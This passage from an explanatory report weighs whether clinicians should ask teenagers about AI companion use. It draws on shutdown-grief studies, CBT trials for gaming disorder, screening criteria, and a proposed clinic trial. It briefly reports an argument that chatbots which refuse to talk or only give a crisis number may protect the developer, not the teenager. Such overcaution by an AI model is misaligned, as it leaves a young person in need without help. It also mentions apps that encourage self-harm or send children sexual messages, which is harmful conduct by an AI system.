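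The study is a very limited guide for families. Reddit posters are probably more attached than ordinary users, and the people who post after a shutdown may differ from those who posted before it. For most changes short of a complete loss, Do and colleagues included only those that had provoked documented complaints, which may exaggerate the typical reaction. They also studied whole communities and could not follow individual teenagers. Unlike a company, a parent who takes away an app can sit with the child afterwards.

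Other evidence supports the same conclusion but is no stronger. In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, Replika users expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology they were asked about, and only a pet ranked higher. But people are often wrong about how they will feel. *“Death” of a Chatbot* (2026) describes the Character.AI ban as much needed but reports that several users called it "absolute hell". In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), some users supported stronger protection for minors but wanted time to adjust and something to replace the support they were losing.

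Reducing use gradually is a sensible default for a teenager who is attached to an AI companion. Do and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who were warned that an AI interaction was about to end felt less loss than people who were cut off suddenly, especially if they were strongly attached. *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)* recommends reducing contact in steps, as therapists do when they space out the last sessions. *Navigating AI in Mental Health Care and Psychotherapy* adds that a plan should specify who will provide human support and which warning signs mean the patient should come back.

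No study appears to have compared gradual with sudden removal in teenagers. If an app is encouraging self-harm or sending a child sexual messages, a parent may still need to block it at once, and the child will then need company and an explanation that evening. Owen slept well after one annoyed evening without ChatGPT at his grandmother's, so his doctor has little reason to worry that cutting back will badly distress him.

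### What trials of gaming treatment show

Gaming disorder has the closest thing to a tested treatment. The most studied treatment is cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), in which patients learn to recognise and change the thoughts and habits that maintain a problem. In *Overview of systematic reviews and meta-analyses on problematic video game use*, Nagata, Helmer and colleagues (2026) examined 51 reviews. They found the strongest evidence for CBT, but rated the certainty of the evidence as low to moderate.

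*Relapse prevention therapy for internet gaming disorder* (André, Kapetanovic and colleagues, 2023) tested a short form of CBT in three Swedish child psychiatry clinics. The trial randomly assigned patients aged 13 to 18 to usual care or to five to seven sessions on setting goals, recognising risky situations and planning other activities, and analysed 102 of them. Three months after the start, scores on a gaming scale that runs from 7 to 35 had fallen by 9.9 points with the therapy and 5.1 with usual care, a substantial difference of 0.77 standard deviations.

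But patients and clinicians knew who was getting the new therapy, and the patients rated their own gaming. The therapy group also started 2.2 points higher and so had more room to improve, though the benefit remained after adjusting for this. Patients under usual care improved too, and much of that care was ADHD medication or counselling. Some of them may have gamed less because someone treated another problem, but there was no untreated group to compare them with.

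Lindenberg, Kewitz and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Behavioral Therapy vs Media Literacy for Prevention of Gaming Disorder*, ran a much larger trial in German schools. They assigned 1,793 pupils to four sessions of either CBT or lessons on topics such as privacy and cyberbullying. A year later, the two groups' symptoms did not differ significantly. Among the 205 pupils who started with at least two DSM-5 signs, the CBT group scored 14.7 on the main symptom scale and the other group scored 17.7, a difference of 0.30 standard deviations.

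Even for those high-risk pupils, the advantage appeared on only one of the trial's measures of gaming and internet use. CBT had no significant advantage on depression, well-being or quality of life. A clinician wants a patient to sleep, attend school and see friends again, which a lower symptom score doesn't guarantee.

These results may not carry over to AI companions. Nearly three-quarters of the Swedish patients were boys, and about half had ADHD or attention deficit disorder. A therapist can help a boy replace an evening of gaming with football, but a girl who gives up a chatbot may lose the only confidant she has. She may also need the chatbot for homework, so avoiding it completely could be impractical.

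The evidence is limited even for related problems. *Effectiveness of Psychological Treatments for Problematic Use of Internet, Video Games* found that most treatments for adolescents targeted gaming and that researchers had not agreed on a standard number of sessions. CBT methods are still reasonable to try with a patient who wants to cut back on a chatbot, provided the therapist explains that they are untested for this purpose.

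### The standard criteria for screening

A scored test for every healthy teenager has to meet stricter criteria than a question to a tired patient like Owen. Wilson and Jungner's *Principles and Practice of Screening for Disease*, published by the World Health Organization in 1968, lists ten criteria for screening. Among them, doctors should understand the condition and have a suitable test, an accepted treatment and enough facilities to provide it, and the cost should be reasonable.

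The US Preventive Services Task Force, an expert panel, uses similar criteria but leaves out cost. It grades services by weighing their benefits against their harms. A grade of A or B means it recommends the service, and an I means the evidence is insufficient. The Task Force's *Depression and Suicide Risk in Children and Adolescents* (2022) gives a B to depression screening at ages 12 to 18.

That grade appears to be current in December 2026, and no newer recommendation seems to have replaced the one from 2022. The task force usually meets three times a year, but it had not met for a year when the health secretary named eight new members on 17 September, according to Reuters' *US Health Secretary Kennedy Jr. adds eight new members to key health committee* (2026).

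| Criterion | Depression at ages 12–18 | Reliance on AI |
|---|---|---|
| A defined condition | Major depressive disorder, with agreed criteria | No agreed criteria |
| An accurate test | One questionnaire (PHQ-A) had a sensitivity of 73% and a specificity of 94% in one study | No scale compared with a clinical interview |
| An effective treatment | 13 randomised trials with 2,156 participants, with benefits from therapy and medication | No tested treatment |
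| Benefit greater than harm | Moderate benefit, with moderate certainty | Unknown |

Reliance on AI does not meet the first criterion, because it is not an illness and there is no agreed point at which it would become a disorder. Its usual course is also unknown. A 14-year-old who confides in a chatbot every night in March may lose interest by September without any help, and a screening programme would then count her as a success.

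The accuracy figures for depression are less impressive than the grade suggests. If 3% of teenagers are depressed, the PHQ-A gives 80 positive results per 1,000, and only 22 are correct. If 11% are depressed, 80 of 133 are correct. A test can still be worth using when most of its positive results are wrong, if doctors know roughly how often this happens and can offer something useful to those who do have the condition. With AI reliance, doctors don't know how often positive results are wrong and have nothing useful to offer those who have the problem.

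The task force also recommended depression screening without direct proof that it helps, because it found no study that compared the health of screened and unscreened adolescents. It reasoned that the tests find depression and that treatment relieves it, so screening should help. Two trials found that screening for suicide risk caused no extra short-term distress, but no study had measured harms such as stigma or unnecessary medication. Canada's equivalent task force had judged the evidence insufficient in 2005 and was updating its advice in 2022.

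The American panel gave screening for suicide risk an I, for insufficient evidence, although suicide is far more serious than late-night chatbot use. In the only accuracy study the panel accepted, the test wrongly flagged 40% of the adolescents who were not at risk. No scale for AI reliance has even that much evidence. A clinic that wants to screen can use a depression questionnaire, which may also pick up some of the teenagers whose chatbot use is part of a larger problem.

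### Four ways to proceed

The American Academy of Pediatrics recommends asking everyone one open question. The best argument for this is that most young people who ask chatbots for mental health advice tell nobody, and tiredness or low mood doesn't point to chatbot use in particular. Asking everyone also avoids singling anyone out.

One argument against asking everyone is that even one question takes time. If the English figure of 2.7% is right, a doctor would have to ask about 37 teenagers to find one who had used AI for mental health support in the past year. With the American figure of 19.2% from the survey by McBain and colleagues, it would be about five. The surveys come from different countries and may have used different wording, so neither figure is conclusive. The task force cites a survey in which only 46% of primary care doctors said they always asked adolescents about their mental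 health. A question about chatbots would not be worth adding if it displaced the question about mental health.

**Asking only when something suggests a need** would save time for the patients most likely to benefit. Okechukwu and colleagues found that AI use for mental health support was concentrated among minority and more vulnerable students. In their German trial, Lindenberg and colleagues found a benefit only in high-risk pupils. But they identified those pupils by giving everyone a questionnaire, so their result supports targeting treatment more than limiting who is asked. A doctor who waits for a sign will miss the cheerful girl with good marks who has told only ChatGPT that she wants to die. The doctor might find out by asking the usual questions about suicide, if she answers honestly.

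**A scored scale for everyone** would not depend on whether a doctor remembers to ask or how they ask, and some teenagers may admit on a form what they would not say aloud. Clinics could also compare scores over time. However, no AI scale has a tested cut-off.

Screening everyone can also be difficult in practice. Clinics in the Swedish gaming trial were meant to screen every new patient aged 13 to 18, but André and colleagues could register results for only 622 of 2,630, partly because of technical problems. Of those 622 patients, 123 met the cut-off. An ordinary clinic without a research team might do worse, and would still have to assess everyone who scored high. McBain and colleagues note that four in ten American teenagers with a recent major depressive episode report getting no mental health services, so extra assessments could delay care for patients with a known illness.

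**Asking no routine questions** suits someone who thinks visits are too short and companies should fix their products. A company can change millions of conversations at once, which a doctor seeing one teenager at a time cannot do. Schleider and Morris (2026), in *Debate*, argue that general chatbots should connect people with proven support. They say that refusing to talk or just giving a crisis number may protect the developer without meeting the teenager's immediate need. The academy's 2026 policy similarly calls for privacy and safety by default on platforms that minors use.

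Better design would probably help more young people than any question in a clinic, but companies can work on that while doctors keep asking about AI companions. A doctor can't redesign ChatGPT, and her patient may be losing sleep this week. Design changes can also create work for clinicians, as the distress over the Character.AI ban suggests.

For now, one open question about AI is the best choice wherever a clinician already takes a social history, because it takes little time and needs no scoring. It is reasonable to leave the question out of a ten-minute visit for a sprained ankle. This is a judgement based on the time required and the plausibility of a benefit, since no trial has shown that asking about AI improves anyone's health.

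### A trial that could decide

Researchers could compare four approaches by randomly assigning clinics to usual care, one open question for everyone, questions only when there is a sign of trouble, or a scored scale for everyone. They would have to assign whole clinics rather than individual patients, because a doctor who has learned to ask some patients might also ask the others. Every clinic would keep its usual depression screening and get the same guidance on how to respond to worrying answers. The scale would first need a cut-off score tested against clinical interviews.

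After a year, interviewers who didn't know which group a clinic was in would assess patients' sleep, school attendance, friendships and depression. The researchers would also record self-harm, unnecessary referrals, quarrels at home over the chatbot and how many minutes each approach took away from other topics. Spending fewer hours with a chatbot would not count as a success on its own.

The main difficulty is the number of patients a study would need. Suppose that 5% of patients have harmful use, and that asking leads to help that improves their health by 0.3 standard deviations, about the advantage of CBT among the high-risk German pupils. Averaged over all patients, the improvement is only 0.015 standard deviations. Detecting that would take roughly 70,000 patients in each group.

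It would be more practical to identify the 5% of patients with harmful use at the start and follow them closely. Researchers could identify them through confidential interviews in every clinic, covering sleep, school and media in general to avoid drawing special attention to AI. Detecting a difference of 0.3 would then require about 175 patients with harmful use per group, which means interviewing about 3,500 patients per group. The real number would be higher, because patients at the same clinic tend to resemble each other and some would drop out. The interviewers would also have to tell the clinic about any patient in danger, whichever group the clinic was in.

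No trial of this kind appears to be under way as of early December 2026. The nearest studies concern treatment and prevention. Lindenberg and colleagues report that PROTECTai, a chatbot-supported version of their programme, is being evaluated, and that a European trial called BootStRaP is examining which techniques prevent problematic internet use. *A flexible module-based cognitive behavioral therapy for gaming disorder* (Arvidson, Hofstedt and Söderpalm Gordh, 2025) sets out the plan for a Swedish trial of CBT in modules. These studies may improve the help clinicians can offer, but none compares ways of asking about AI companions.
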